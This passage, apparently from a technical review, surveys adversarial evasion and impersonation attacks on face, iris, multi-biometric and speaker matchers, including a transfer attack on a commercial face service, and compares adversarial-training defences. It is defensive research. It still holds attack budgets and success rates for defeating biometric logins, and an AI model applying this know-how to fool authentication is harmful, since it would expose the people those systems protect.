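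A rough estimate from the success rates suggests that most of the asymmetry between impostor and genuine pairs comes from their distance to the threshold. PGD flips the decision on half of the impostor pairs at about 0.7 grey levels and half of the genuine pairs at about 1.3, interpolating between the rows of the table. If the median pair in each group scores close to the mean, the attack moves an impostor score by about 0.34 per grey level and a genuine score by about 0.30, so the two kinds of pair are almost equally easy to shift.

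A stricter threshold should then reverse the order and make impersonation the harder attack. With the threshold at 0.45, the mean genuine score would be 0.16 above it and the mean impostor score 0.46 below it. If scores moved at the same rates, PGD would change the decision on half of the genuine pairs at about 0.5 grey levels and on half of the impostor pairs at about 1.4. This straight-line estimate somewhat exaggerates how easy evasion would be, because the weakest genuine pairs would fail at 0.45 without any attack and the rest would have a higher mean score. Impersonation would still not be hard, since a change of 1.4 grey levels is invisible.

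Rodriguez Chivata, Ghiani and colleagues (2026), in *A Valid Watermark Is Not a Valid Identity*, tested half of this prediction. They ran white-box PGD evasion attacks on ArcFace and on the same kind of FaceNet model that Mahmoudifar used, with thresholds set at FMRs of 1% and 0.1%. Their frontal portraits come from the Chicago Face Database and FaceLab London, and the two photographs in each pair differ mainly in facial expression. The attacked photograph also carries an invisible watermark, because the paper mainly studies whether such a mark survives the attack.

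The rates below are for an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 256 × 256 pixel image, this budget would change each value by about 0.6 grey levels. The attack changes only the face, so the pixels there change by more.

| Photographs | Network | Evasion at FMR 1% | Evasion at FMR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | ArcFace | 1.9% | 15.8% |
| Chicago | FaceNet | 31.0% | 69.6% |
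| London | ArcFace | 34.3% | 64.7% |
| London | FaceNet | 50.0% | 84.3% |

The last two columns differ only in the threshold, and tightening it raises the evasion rate in every row. At twice the budget, the threshold makes little difference because the attack succeeds on at least 95% of the pairs at both settings.

These figures come from one of two watermarking methods. Evasion succeeded even more often with the other method, which changes the picture more, perhaps because the watermark had already lowered some genuine scores. The exact rates may therefore be too high for ordinary photographs, but the effect of the threshold appears with both watermarks. Rodriguez Chivata and colleagues did not test impersonation, so that half of the prediction remains an estimate.

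An attack on finished crops might not work on the original photograph, because alignment and rescaling could destroy the perturbation. In this experiment, the attacker changed the photograph before those steps and computed the gradient through them. Alignment evidently offers little protection against an attacker who knows how it works and can include it in the gradient calculation.

### Fifteen face networks compared

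One network could be unusually fragile, but Yang and colleagues tested 15 undefended ones in 2020, using 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of press photographs. For nine of these networks, the table gives the median, in grey levels, of the smallest budget at which the basic iterative method (PGD without a random start) succeeds. LMCL, AM-Softmax and ArcFace are training losses that demand an extra gap between the embeddings of different people. Softmax is the ordinary classification loss, which does not require that gap.

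| Network and training loss | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Evasion | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, triplet loss | 27.9 | 99.2% | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| MobileFace, LMCL | 1.2 | 99.5% | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV1, LMCL | 1.5 | 99.5% | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| MobileNet, LMCL | 3.8 | 99.4% | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| ResNet50, LMCL | 40.3 | 99.7% | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| IResNet50, LMCL | 43.6 | 99.7% | 1.78 | 1.09 |
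| IResNet50, ArcFace | 43.6 | 99.7% | 1.72 | 1.25 |
| IResNet50, AM-Softmax | 43.6 | 99.2% | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| IResNet50, softmax | 43.6 | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 |

Across all 15 networks, the median perturbation PGD needs ranges from 1.06 to 1.78 grey levels for evasion and from 0.77 to 1.41 for impersonation. FGSM needs 9% to 66% more, depending on the network and the goal. This range includes the result for Mahmoudifar's matcher, where FGSM needed about 25% more than PGD.

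In the last four rows, which share one architecture, the losses with an extra gap don't help against impersonation, even though they push different people's embeddings further apart. Impersonation takes the largest change, 1.41 grey levels, on the network trained with plain softmax, compared with 1.25 for ArcFace and 1.09 for LMCL. ArcFace and LMCL are slightly better against evasion. Yang and colleagues conclude that learning more discriminative embeddings does not substantially improve robustness.

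*AGVBench* (2026) compares 30 kinds of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) for recognising people by their veins, across five datasets and seven architectures. The methods that gave the best clean accuracy often left models more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

Larger networks are somewhat harder to attack. Among the networks trained with LMCL, impersonation takes a perturbation of 0.77 to 0.94 grey levels against the five with fewer than four million parameters, and 1.05 and 1.09 against the two with more than 40 million. Size is not the only factor, since MobileFace, the smallest network, does better than MobileNet, which has three times as many parameters. The gain is a fraction of one grey level, which is too small to be useful as a defence.

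### Is impersonation harder than evasion?

In the white-box tests by Yang and colleagues, impersonation needs a smaller perturbation than evasion for 14 of the 15 networks. The result holds for the same 14 under every white-box attack they ran, in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Yet they write twice that impersonation is the harder attack, and Deb and colleagues also call evasion generally more effective.

FaceNet is the exception. Yang and colleagues set its threshold at a cosine of 0.42, whereas Mahmoudifar used 0.227 for a network of the same family and found impersonation much easier. That fits the estimate above, in which a stricter threshold makes evasion the easier attack. But the network trained with AM-Softmax has an even higher threshold, 0.46, and is still easier to impersonate than to evade. Thresholds from different networks are not on a common scale, so the order depends on how far a network's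 typical genuine and impostor scores lie from its own threshold.

The claim that impersonation is harder has much stronger support for transfer attacks. Li and Shao (2025), in *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, ran the momentum iterative method on 12 networks of the kinds that Yang and colleagues had tested, with a budget of eight grey levels and ten steps. Evasion and impersonation both succeeded on 100% of the pairs on the network that supplied the gradients. Li and Shao then tried each set of perturbed images on three other networks, and evasion had the higher success rate in 32 of the 36 combinations.

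| Perturbation computed on | Tried on | Evasion | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | ArcFace | 45.4% | 23.9% |
| SphereFace | FaceNet | 63.2% | 27.9% |
| ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | 83.3% | 60.3% |
| MobileFace | ShuffleNetV1 | 93.4% | 96.3% |

A likely reason is that evasion does not require good aim. A perturbation made for one network still moves the embedding in another, but partly in a direction that has nothing to do with the reference sample. If it turns the embedding by an angle φ in such an unrelated direction, the new score is roughly

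s_new ≈ s · cos φ

With φ = 70°, an average genuine pair from Mahmoudifar's test would fall from 0.61 to 0.21, just below the threshold of 0.227. An average impostor pair would stay near zero. A large change can therefore cause a false non-match even if it is badly aimed, but a false match requires the substitute's direction to be roughly right in the target network too.

This advantage shrinks when the two networks are alike. MobileFace and ShuffleNetV1, in the last row, are both small networks trained with LMCL, and a perturbation computed on one keeps much of its intended effect on the other. The result then depends again on the distance to the threshold, and ShuffleNetV1 needed the smallest change of all 15 networks for white-box impersonation.

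The perturbation budget also affects which attack succeeds more often. When Li and Shao halved it to four grey levels, attacks from MobileFace on ShuffleNetV1 succeeded on 44.2% of pairs for evasion and 70.5% for impersonation. On ResNet50, where evasion had succeeded more often at eight grey levels, the rates became 31.3% for evasion and 42.6% for impersonation. Impersonation is therefore generally harder than evasion when attacks transfer between dissimilar networks at a large budget, but not for most white-box attacks at the thresholds researchers use.

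### What transfer attacks achieve

Transfer rates vary widely with the choice of networks, so a single figure is not very informative. *Adv-TGD* (2026) includes results for TI-DIM, an older gradient attack designed to transfer. TI-DIM computes gradients on randomly transformed copies of the image and smooths them, so that the perturbation depends less on the details of the substitute. Against four face networks on two photo collections, its impersonation success rate ranged from 13% to 64% and averaged 41%.

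Without an attack, the networks already accepted 4.3% of these pairs on average, and one network accepted 13.6% on one collection. The attack raised that rate to 51%, so more than a quarter of the pairs accepted under attack may have been accepted anyway. FaceNet had the lowest acceptance rates under attack, about 13% and 14%, up from 1% and 2% without it.

The attacks also worked on a commercial service. Yang and colleagues computed perturbations on four public networks and submitted the images to Microsoft's face service without knowing its inner workings. Evasion succeeded on 76.7% of the pairs and impersonation on 65.0%. They set the service's threshold themselves to maximize accuracy on their test photographs. That threshold is probably looser than one a login system would use, so impersonation would likely succeed less often against a login system. The results describe the service as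 it was in 2020.

All these transfer attacks had several times the budget that a white-box attack needs, and most still failed on many of the pairs. Hiding the network from the attacker therefore helps, but a designer can't rely on it, because a substitute network of similar design can raise the success rate above 90%.

### Eyes, palms and fingerprints

There is less evidence on other traits, and it is harder to compare. Many iris matchers have no gradient that these attacks can use. They pass the image through a fixed set of filters and store only the sign of each result, as a string of bits called an iris code. The matcher accepts a pair of codes if their Hamming distance, the share of bits that differ, is small enough. A small change in a pixel usually leaves every bit the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

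In *Adversarial Examples to Fool Iris Recognition Systems*, Soleymani, Dabouei and colleagues (2019) worked around this by training a neural network to imitate the filters of OSIRIS, an open-source iris matcher. The imitation had an error rate below 2%. They then used this network to run an iterated form of FGSM on 3,040 iris images from 231 people. Their threshold was a Hamming distance of 0.32, which corresponds to an FMR of about one in a million, far stricter than in any of the face experiments above.

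With 50 steps of a thousandth of the pixel range each, which can change a pixel by at most 13 grey levels, 57.3% of evasion attempts and 49.5% of impersonation attempts succeeded. With 100 steps, and so up to 25 grey levels, the rates were 98.1% and 95.3%. In the runs with the smallest steps, a successful impersonation changed the picture about 2.7 times as much as a successful evasion. An impersonator has to flip particular bits to match the victim's code, while an evader can flip whichever bits are easiest.

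Soleymani and colleagues also tested a system that compares only 1,024 bits from randomly chosen positions. Keeping the positions secret again made evasion harder but did not prevent it. An evader who did not know them had to change the picture about five times as much as one who did.

These rates may overstate the effect on the real matcher because the final comparison, as described, uses the code that the imitation network produces for the altered picture, not the code that OSIRIS itself would produce. An imitation that is accurate on ordinary irises may be much less accurate on pictures optimised against it.

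*ABRobOcular*, a 2025 benchmark, tests matchers that recognise people from the eye region. It reports an average success rate of about 40% to 50% for five white-box attacks on verification, including FGSM and PGD. This is lower than Mahmoudifar's 66% for PGD at the largest budget, but the average includes weaker attacks, so the comparison isn't evidence that eye regions are harder to attack than faces. The benchmark also tests a black-box attack that blends a monocle into the picture, which had success rates from 45% to nearly 100%. An attacker willing to make a larger change may therefore not need gradients.

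Attacking a single trait can defeat a biometric system that combines several. In *Adversarial attack vulnerability for multi‐biometric authentication system*, Lee, Yoon and Choi used FGSM, with ε from 0 to 0.5, against systems that combined fingerprints, palmprints and irises by merging either the three similarity scores or the features behind them. At ε = 0.5, the accuracy of the combined system fell from 99.5% to 1.8% when they attacked the palmprint, to 0.3% when they attacked the iris, and only to 73.1% when they attacked the fingerprint.

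If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, an ε of 0.5 changes each value by up to half the range, or about 128 grey levels. Anyone could see such a change, and it destroys much of the image as well as the features that identify the person. The experiment still shows that two intact traits do not always outweigh a badly corrupted third.

Lee and colleagues interpret the fingerprint result as resilience to adversarial attacks. The combined system could equally have given the fingerprint less weight, so that corrupting it would do little harm even if the fingerprint matcher were fragile. Attacking each matcher separately, with perturbation budgets of a few grey levels, would distinguish between the two explanations.

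## How adversarial training changes a matcher

Adversarial training attacks the network with FGSM or PGD as it learns and adjusts its parameters so that the attacks do less harm. Yang and colleagues found it the most robust of the defences they tried on face matchers, though it lowered accuracy on unaltered images and made training computationally demanding. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) still count it among the most effective defences for image classifiers, and note that attacks tailored to the alternatives later broke most of them.

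### Attack, update, repeat

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training samples small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training sample and y is the label for the person it came from. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem. Nobody can solve it exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates the solution. The minimum outside the brackets is ordinary training. One training step goes as follows.

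1. Draw a batch of samples with their labels.
2. Hold θ fixed and run the attack on every sample in the batch.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked samples and its gradient with respect to θ.
4. Move θ a little in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Throw the perturbations away and start again with a new batch.

Recomputing the perturbed images after each update matters because the update changes the network, and a perturbation that worked before may no longer work. If an engineer computed the images once, against the original network, and kept reusing them, the network would learn to handle those images, but new attacks could still succeed.

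Adversarial training methods differ in whether they include unaltered samples. Mądry and colleagues train only on attacked samples, whereas Kilany and Mahfouz define adversarial training as using attacked and unaltered images together. In *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020) train on both attacked and unaltered voice samples and give the two losses equal weight.

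Generating the attack takes up most of the computation in adversarial training. An ordinary update needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and each PGD step adds another of each. With nine attack steps, a training run that took one day therefore takes about ten. The actual time can be somewhat lower because the attack needs gradients only for the input, not the parameters. Pal and colleagues use ten attack steps and also compute the loss on the clean samples, so each update needs about twelve passes in each direction.

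### Training a classifier, testing a matcher

Many face and speaker matchers are first trained as classifiers. During training, the network's last layer has one vector for each person in the training set. This layer compares a sample's embedding with each vector, and the loss is low when the embedding is much closer to the right person's vector than to the others. After training, engineers discard the layer and compare embeddings with each other.

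The simplest way to train such a network adversarially is to keep this arrangement and use PGD to raise the classification loss. The attack then pushes an embedding away from its own class vector and towards the vectors of other people in the training set. An attacker at a login instead pushes the score against one enrolled sample past a threshold. This difference is also why robustness guarantees for classifiers do not carry over to face matchers, according to *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2024).

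A made-up example in two dimensions shows how the mismatch can cause a false rejection. A person's class vector points at 0°. The embedding of a new photograph lies at 20° and that of the enrolled photograph at −20°, so their score is cos 40° = 0.77. The nearest class vector belonging to another person points at 120°. An attack then moves the new photograph's embedding to 50°. This is 50° from its own class vector and 70° from the other, so the classifier still identifies the person correctly and its loss is close to zero. But the score against the enrolled photograph drops to cos 70° = 0.34, and a matcher with a threshold of 0.36 rejects the pair.

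A training loss with an added margin between people would correct this sooner. But it would still measure angles to class vectors, not the angle between two photographs' embeddings that the matcher uses.

The other possible drawback is that training may stabilise embeddings much less for people outside the training set. Pal and colleagues' results cannot show whether this happens, because they trained and tested on different recordings of the same 251 speakers.

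### Training on pairs and triplets

Attacking distances between embeddings during training removes part of the mismatch. The contrastive loss does this for pairs. With d for the distance between two embeddings and m for a margin, it is

same person: d(x₁, x₂)  
different people: max(0, m − d(x₁, x₂))

The triplet loss combines both cases. It takes a sample x, a second sample p of the same person and a sample n of someone else, and asks that x be closer to p than to n by at least m. Under attack it becomes

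max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of max(0, d(x + δ, p) − d(x + δ, n) + m)

According to *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (Panum, Wang and colleagues, 2021), adversarial training is harder for a matcher than for a classifier because the loss for one sample depends on the samples paired with it. Finding the exact worst case would require perturbing the whole training set at once, so the paper's method perturbs one member of each pair or triplet instead.

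Perturbing x, as in the formula above, comes closest to a login, where the attacker controls the new sample and the enrolled one is fixed, but Panum and colleagues perturb p. They worried that attacking distances to other classes would make those distances too small and training unstable, so their training attack only pushes samples of the same class apart, which corresponds to evasion. Their test attack does the same, so their results provide little evidence about impersonation.

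The experiments used photographs of birds, cars and products sold on eBay, with half of the classes for training and half for testing. For networks trained with the contrastive loss, the table gives the share of test images whose nearest neighbour in embedding space belongs to the same class. The attack is five-step PGD with ε = 0.01, which is about 2.6 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

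| Images | Training | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ordinary | 59.1% | 3.9% |
| Birds | adversarial | 58.2% | 20.3% |
| Cars | ordinary | 74.0% | 1.4% |
| Cars | adversarial | 72.1% | 35.7% |
| Products | ordinary | 71.8% | 0.7% |
| Products | adversarial | 66.7% | 53.6% |

Robustness carries over to classes the network has never seen, but unevenly. Under attack, the adversarially trained product network keeps 80% of its clean accuracy and the bird network only 35%. The product network was trained on about 11,000 classes and the bird network on 100, so a large number of training identities may help, although birds and products differ in many other ways. If it does help, face matchers would benefit, because their training sets contain many thousands of people.

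The choice of the negative, n, matters at least as much, and the search for the hardest one should come after the perturbation. Suppose Bea is the stranger most similar to Anna's photograph, with a score of 0.30. After an attack, the photograph's embedding scores 0.25 against Bea and 0.45 against Carla. A triplet with Carla pushes the attacked embedding away from the person it has come to resemble, while a triplet with Bea would teach the network almost nothing.

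Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, added a triplet loss to the adversarial training of classifiers of small photographs. The loss pushes each attacked image away from a "negative", the closest image of another class in the batch. Accuracy under their strongest PGD test was 50.0%, compared with 45.2% for plain adversarial training. With a randomly chosen negative it was 45.6%, so nearly all of the benefit came from choosing the closest one. They searched only within the batch because searching the whole training set is slow and because extremely hard negatives, those very close to the attacked image, can slow learning.

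Training a matcher to resist impersonation also requires choosing a target before the attack starts. It would make sense to run the attack towards that target and then look again for the nearest stranger.

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, Ke (2025) argues that pair-based adversarial training can fail to settle because its targets are embeddings, which move with every update, while a classifier's labels stay fixed. Ke's tests group images into clusters and let the attacker alter every image, which is harder to defend against than an attack on a login, where one side of the comparison is fixed. Under ten-step PGD that could change each pixel by up to eight grey levels, adversarial training raised the share of correct nearest neighbours from 7.2% to 18.0% on bird images and from 16.3% to 38.1% on clothing images.

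Ke's own method trains several networks on different parts of the data and attacks them all together to produce the training samples. It reached 24.0% and 43.2%. The networks vote on the final answer. Ke chose voting partly because an attacker cannot compute gradients through it, so some of the gain might disappear against an attack designed to get around the vote. But each network was more robust on its own than the other defences, so voting can't account for the whole gain.

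### TRADES and the price of a stable embedding

Plain adversarial training uses one loss to ask for two things, that the network recognise people and that perturbations not disturb it. TRADES, a method from 2019, separates them. In Ke's notation, for a classifier C and an attacked version x′ of the sample, it minimises the average of

L(C(x), y) + λ · L(C(x′), C(x))

The first term measures whether the answer for the clean sample is right. The second measures how far the attack moves the answer, right or wrong, and does not need the label. The weight λ sets the price of instability. For a matcher, a natural version is

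matching loss on clean samples + λ · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

where f is the embedding network. Panum and colleagues propose a nearly identical objective as an alternative to attacking pairs.

The training loss is the clean loss plus λ times the instability term. In a hypothetical example, network A has a clean loss of 0.10 and an instability term of 0.30, while network B has 0.22 and 0.08. At λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.13 for A and 0.23 for B, so training favors A, the more accurate network. At λ = 1, the totals are 0.40 and 0.30, so training favors B. The totals are equal at λ = 0.12/0.22, or about 0.55.

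If λ is too large, training may produce a network that maps every face to the same point. Such a network has an instability term of zero but cannot tell people apart. Only the first term prevents this collapse, and its influence shrinks as λ grows.

The attack inside this objective compares a picture with itself, so it has the zero-gradient problem described earlier for evasion. Unless the attack starts from a randomly perturbed copy, x′ stays equal to x and the second term has no effect.

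TRADES did badly in Ke's tests. On birds it raised the share of correct nearest neighbours under attack only from 7.2% to 10.8%, and on clothes it lowered it from 16.3% to 11.4%. Ke blames the lack of fixed targets, but the second term may instead have had too little effect, because of a small λ or a weak training attack. In all four combinations of images and network that Ke tested, the TRADES network was more accurate on clean images than the undefended one, whereas robustness is expected to reduce clean accuracy. Ke's results are therefore stronger evidence that TRADES needs careful adaptation than that it is unsuited to matchers.

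Adversarial training may reduce clean accuracy more than is needed for robustness. Wang and colleagues studied training images that an attack could push over the decision boundary with less than 0.8 grey levels. Reducing the training perturbation for these images from eight grey levels to that size improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robustness. Doing the same to the remaining images ruined robustness. The experiment used a ten-class classifier, so it only suggests what might happen with matchers, where the equivalent would be pairs whose score is very close to the threshold.

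### How far an embedding can move

Successful training makes embeddings move less under attack. Let r be the largest distance by which any perturbation within the budget can move the embedding of a sample x:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ r for every allowed δ

Let t be the enrolled embedding, which has length one and which the attacker can't change. The change in the similarity score is then

|s(x + δ) − s(x)| = |(f(x + δ) − f(x)) · t| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ · ‖t‖ ≤ r

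The middle step holds because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. No score can therefore move by more than r, whoever the template belongs to, so a pair whose score is more than r from the threshold is safe from both evasion and impersonation. If the attacker could alter both samples, as in Ke's clustering tests, the limit would be 2r.

The new embedding also has length one, which gives a slightly tighter bound. A distance of r corresponds to a turn by an angle φ, where r = 2 sin(φ/2), so the attack can change the angle between sample and template by at most φ. In an example with a threshold of 0.36, r = 0.20 gives a φ of about 11.5°.

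| Pair | Clean score | Worst score, from r | Worst score, from φ | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.44 | yes |
| Genuine | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | yes, by the angle bound |
| Genuine | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.26 | not guaranteed |
| Impostor | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.39 | not guaranteed |
| Impostor | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | yes |

An attack may still fail when the result is "not guaranteed". Reaching the worst score requires a perturbation that turns the embedding by the full 11.5° in exactly the right direction, and such a perturbation may not exist.

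Mahmoudifar's undefended face matcher gives a rough idea of how far adversarial training must reduce r. PGD moved a typical impostor score by roughly 0.34 per grey level, so r at one grey level must be at least that large. The average impostor pair scored 0.24 below the threshold. To guarantee that this pair stays below the threshold at eight grey levels, r would have to be under 0.24 at that budget, or about 0.03 per grey level, a reduction by a factor of about eleven.

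A smaller r makes a matcher safer only if the distance between the scores and the threshold shrinks by less than r does. In Mahmoudifar's test, the average genuine and impostor scores were 0.62 apart. If training halved r but also moved different people's embeddings closer together and halved that gap, the network would be no safer than before. Because training shifts the scores, the operator has to set the threshold again afterwards.

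Panum and colleagues looked for the geometric effect directly. They trained two networks, one normally and one adversarially, to place artificial data from two classes on a circle, then attacked both with PGD. The adversarially trained network's embeddings shifted much less. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and can't be plotted as clearly, but running PGD to maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ gives an estimate of r for them.

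The PGD estimate of r is only a lower bound, because a better attack might find a larger shift, and the safety argument needs an upper bound. Adversarial training does not provide one, but certified methods do, by building a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output never moves further than its input. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such networks, the accuracy they certify is a lower bound on their true robust accuracy. *LipSim* (2023) uses such a network to measure how alike two images look, and Paik and colleagues use one for faces.

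A matcher rescales its embeddings to length one, which makes robustness harder to guarantee. If the vector has length ℓ before rescaling, an ℓ2 perturbation of size e can turn it by at most arcsin(e/ℓ), so shorter vectors can be turned further. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 112 × 112 colour crop by one grey level has an ℓ2 size of 0.76. To keep the turn below 11.5°, the vector must then have a length of 3.8, or about 30 if every value changes by eight grey levels. Paik and colleagues likewise find that the perturbation size a matcher is guaranteed to withstand grows in proportion to the vector's length. That size was very small with a typical training method, so they had to develop another method to increase it.

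### Training with a single FGSM step

FGSM needs only one gradient, so adversarial training with it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, while nine-step PGD takes ten times as much. For a network that takes weeks to train, that difference can determine whether adversarial training is done at all. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used FGSM with a random start to train a classifier of small photographs in six minutes. It reached 45% accuracy against PGD attacks that changed each pixel by up to eight grey levels.

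Adversarial training with FGSM can fail suddenly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. Training seems to go well, then accuracy under PGD quickly falls to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises. FGSM tries only one point per sample, the one that the gradient at the starting point predicts will be worst. Training can lower the loss at that point either by making the network stable throughout the perturbation budget or by bending the loss so sharply around the sample that the gradient points to a harmless perturbation.

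The earlier two-pixel example has the second kind of loss. The loss is much higher at another corner than at the one FGSM picks, so a trainer who checks only FGSM's corner would miss this and conclude that the network is robust.

Pal and colleagues' speaker networks show a gap of this kind. The network trained with FGSM recognised 57.0% of recordings under FGSM but only 9.6% under PGD with 40 steps. The one trained with ten-step PGD recognised 88.8% under FGSM and 75.6% under 40-step PGD. The FGSM-trained network may not have collapsed in the strict sense, since a collapsed network usually does very well under FGSM and this one did worse than the PGD-trained network. The attack used in training may have been too weak. Either way, a test with FGSM alone would have made the network look far more robust than it was.

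The remedy that takes the least compute is to watch for the failure. Wong and colleagues periodically run a short PGD attack on some training samples and stop training when accuracy under that attack drops. The training loss can't reveal the failure because it is computed with the attack that has stopped working. They also start FGSM from a random point in the budget and take a step of 1.25ε before projecting back into it.

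In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found that the random start does not reliably prevent the collapse and helps mainly by making the perturbations smaller. They also produced the failure in a network with a single convolutional layer, so it does not require a deep network. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalizes differences in direction between the gradient at the sample and the gradient at a random nearby point. This keeps the loss close to linear within the budget, so one FGSM step is enough. The penalty requires extra gradient computations, which use up part of the time saved.

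Single-step training can work for embeddings. Panum and colleagues obtained all the gains in their table by training with randomly started FGSM and early stopping. They measured those gains with PGD, so the networks had not collapsed. However, their perturbation budget was small, and the risk of collapse grows with the budget.

### Fine-tuning a trained matcher

Most operators adapt a released face network rather than train one from scratch, and adversarial training can also start from a released network. This saves most of the computing time, but the first updates can damage the arrangement of embeddings that made the network accurate.

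The newest work on this problem, *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026), concerns a related task. It adapts networks that identify where a photograph was taken by finding the most similar pictures in a database. Like face matchers, these networks turn each image into a unit-length vector and compare distances. When an attack could change each pixel by at most one grey level, the two released networks tested ranked a picture of the right place first for at most 0.2% of attacked photographs.

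Their loss has three parts. One is the loss from the network's original training, computed on clean images. Another asks that an attacked photograph stay closer to a picture of the same place than to the five most similar pictures of other places. The third is an anchor,

‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖²

where f₀ is a frozen copy of the released network. It resembles the second term of TRADES, with one important difference. The target f₀(x) never moves, so the network can't satisfy the anchor by mapping everything to one point, and the objection that embeddings make unstable targets no longer applies.

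Kira and colleagues compared this with plain adversarial fine-tuning. They decided in advance that the network could lose at most five percentage points of clean accuracy on the validation photographs. Robust accuracy is the average at perturbation sizes of two and four grey levels.

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD | anchored | 4.6 | 47.3% |
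| SuperVLAD | plain, within the five-point limit | none possible | 0% |
| BoQ | anchored | 4.7 | 55.3% |
| BoQ | plain, within the five-point limit | none possible | 0% |

Plain fine-tuning exceeded the limit almost immediately. After three epochs, SuperVLAD had lost 9.5 points, compared with 2.2 with the anchor. Without the limit, plain fine-tuning eventually reached 56.1% and 58.3% under attack, but it overtook the anchored networks only after losing 13 to 14 points of clean accuracy. It was also clearly better on separate test photographs against perturbations of four grey levels. The anchor therefore adds robustness with little loss of clean accuracy up to a point, but an operator who needs resistance to larger perturbations still has to accept a greater loss.

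Several details of the recipe would also matter for a face matcher. The first epoch uses no attack, and the attack budget then rises from a tenth of its final size to the full amount over five epochs. Training stops if the nearest neighbours of a fixed set of images differ too much from those in the original network, which would indicate collapse. In short trial runs, accuracy under attack was 4.8% with an anchor weight of 0.1, 35.4% with a weight of 1 and 30.7% with a weight of 10.

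Adapting only the later layers did not work. With four or eight blocks frozen, accuracy under attack stayed at or below 0.15%, compared with 35.4% when every layer could change. Retraining a small part on top of a frozen network is therefore unlikely to make a matcher robust. Choosing the least similar picture of the same place for the training attack, instead of the most similar, added 5.2 points. This choice suits a login even better, because the new sample has to match whichever photograph is on file, however different it looks.

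On unfamiliar photographs with strong changes of season and light, the anchored networks lost 17 to 24 points of clean accuracy, exceeding the five-point limit. Fine-tuning alone explains some of this, since a copy of SuperVLAD trained without any attack lost 6.5 points on one of these collections. A face matcher could lose accuracy in a similar way if its users' cameras and lighting differed from those in the fine-tuning data. Kira and colleagues suggest applying the anchor to unlabelled images from the place of use, which is possible because the formula uses no labels, but they have not yet tried it.

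## Measured gains and losses from adversarial training

The best-documented adversarially trained face networks withstand perturbations about six to thirteen times as large as undefended networks do, but they make many more mistakes on unaltered photographs. Speaker recognition models show a similar trade-off. There is little direct evidence on how much newer methods have reduced this loss of accuracy in biometric matchers, so the best guide is image classification, where researchers have measured the loss on many more networks.

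### Six trained face networks

Yang and colleagues adversarially trained six face networks on CASIA-WebFace, a public collection of face photographs. The training attack could change each pixel by up to eight grey levels, in nine steps of one level each. One network used PGD training with the ordinary classification loss, and another used TRADES. The other four combined PGD training with losses designed for faces, which enforce an extra gap between different people.

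The defended networks were tested on the same pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) as the undefended ones. The last two columns give the median smallest perturbation budget, in grey levels, at which the basic iterative method succeeds.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Evasion | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (15 networks) | 98.2% to 99.7% | 1.06 to 1.78 | 0.77 to 1.41 |
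| PGD, classification loss | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 |
| PGD, SphereFace loss | 88.9% | 9.88 | 12.69 |
| PGD, ArcFace loss | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 |
| PGD, CosFace loss | 86.2% | 9.83 | 10.02 |
| PGD, AM-Softmax loss | 85.0% | 9.88 | 10.64 |

All six networks have medians of about ten grey levels or more, somewhat above the budget used in training. The choice of loss hardly affects evasion. For impersonation, the SphereFace loss adds about 2.5 grey levels to the result of plain PGD training, but part of this gain may come from a relatively strict threshold.

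Yang and colleagues note that CosFace and AM-Softmax, the last two rows, use the same formula, yet the two networks differ by 1.2 points in accuracy and 0.6 grey levels in impersonation. Other settings or chance must explain these differences. Yang and colleagues also judge TRADES slightly better than plain PGD training, but its advantage of 0.07 to 0.25 grey levels is smaller than the 0.6 between these two networks, so it may not be meaningful.

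All four networks trained with face-specific losses are 2.4 to 6.3 points less accurate than the one trained with the ordinary loss, which makes this drop in accuracy harder to dismiss. A likely reason is that these losses require the extra gap even after the attack has moved the embedding, which is hard to achieve.

### What a median of ten grey levels means

A median of ten means that half of the pairs fail at or below a budget of ten grey levels, so the network is not safe up to that budget. This half includes the pairs that the network gets wrong without any attack, because their smallest successful budget is zero under Yang and colleagues' definition. For the PGD-trained network, these are 8.7% of all pairs. About 45% of the pairs it originally gets right therefore fail at or below the median budget.

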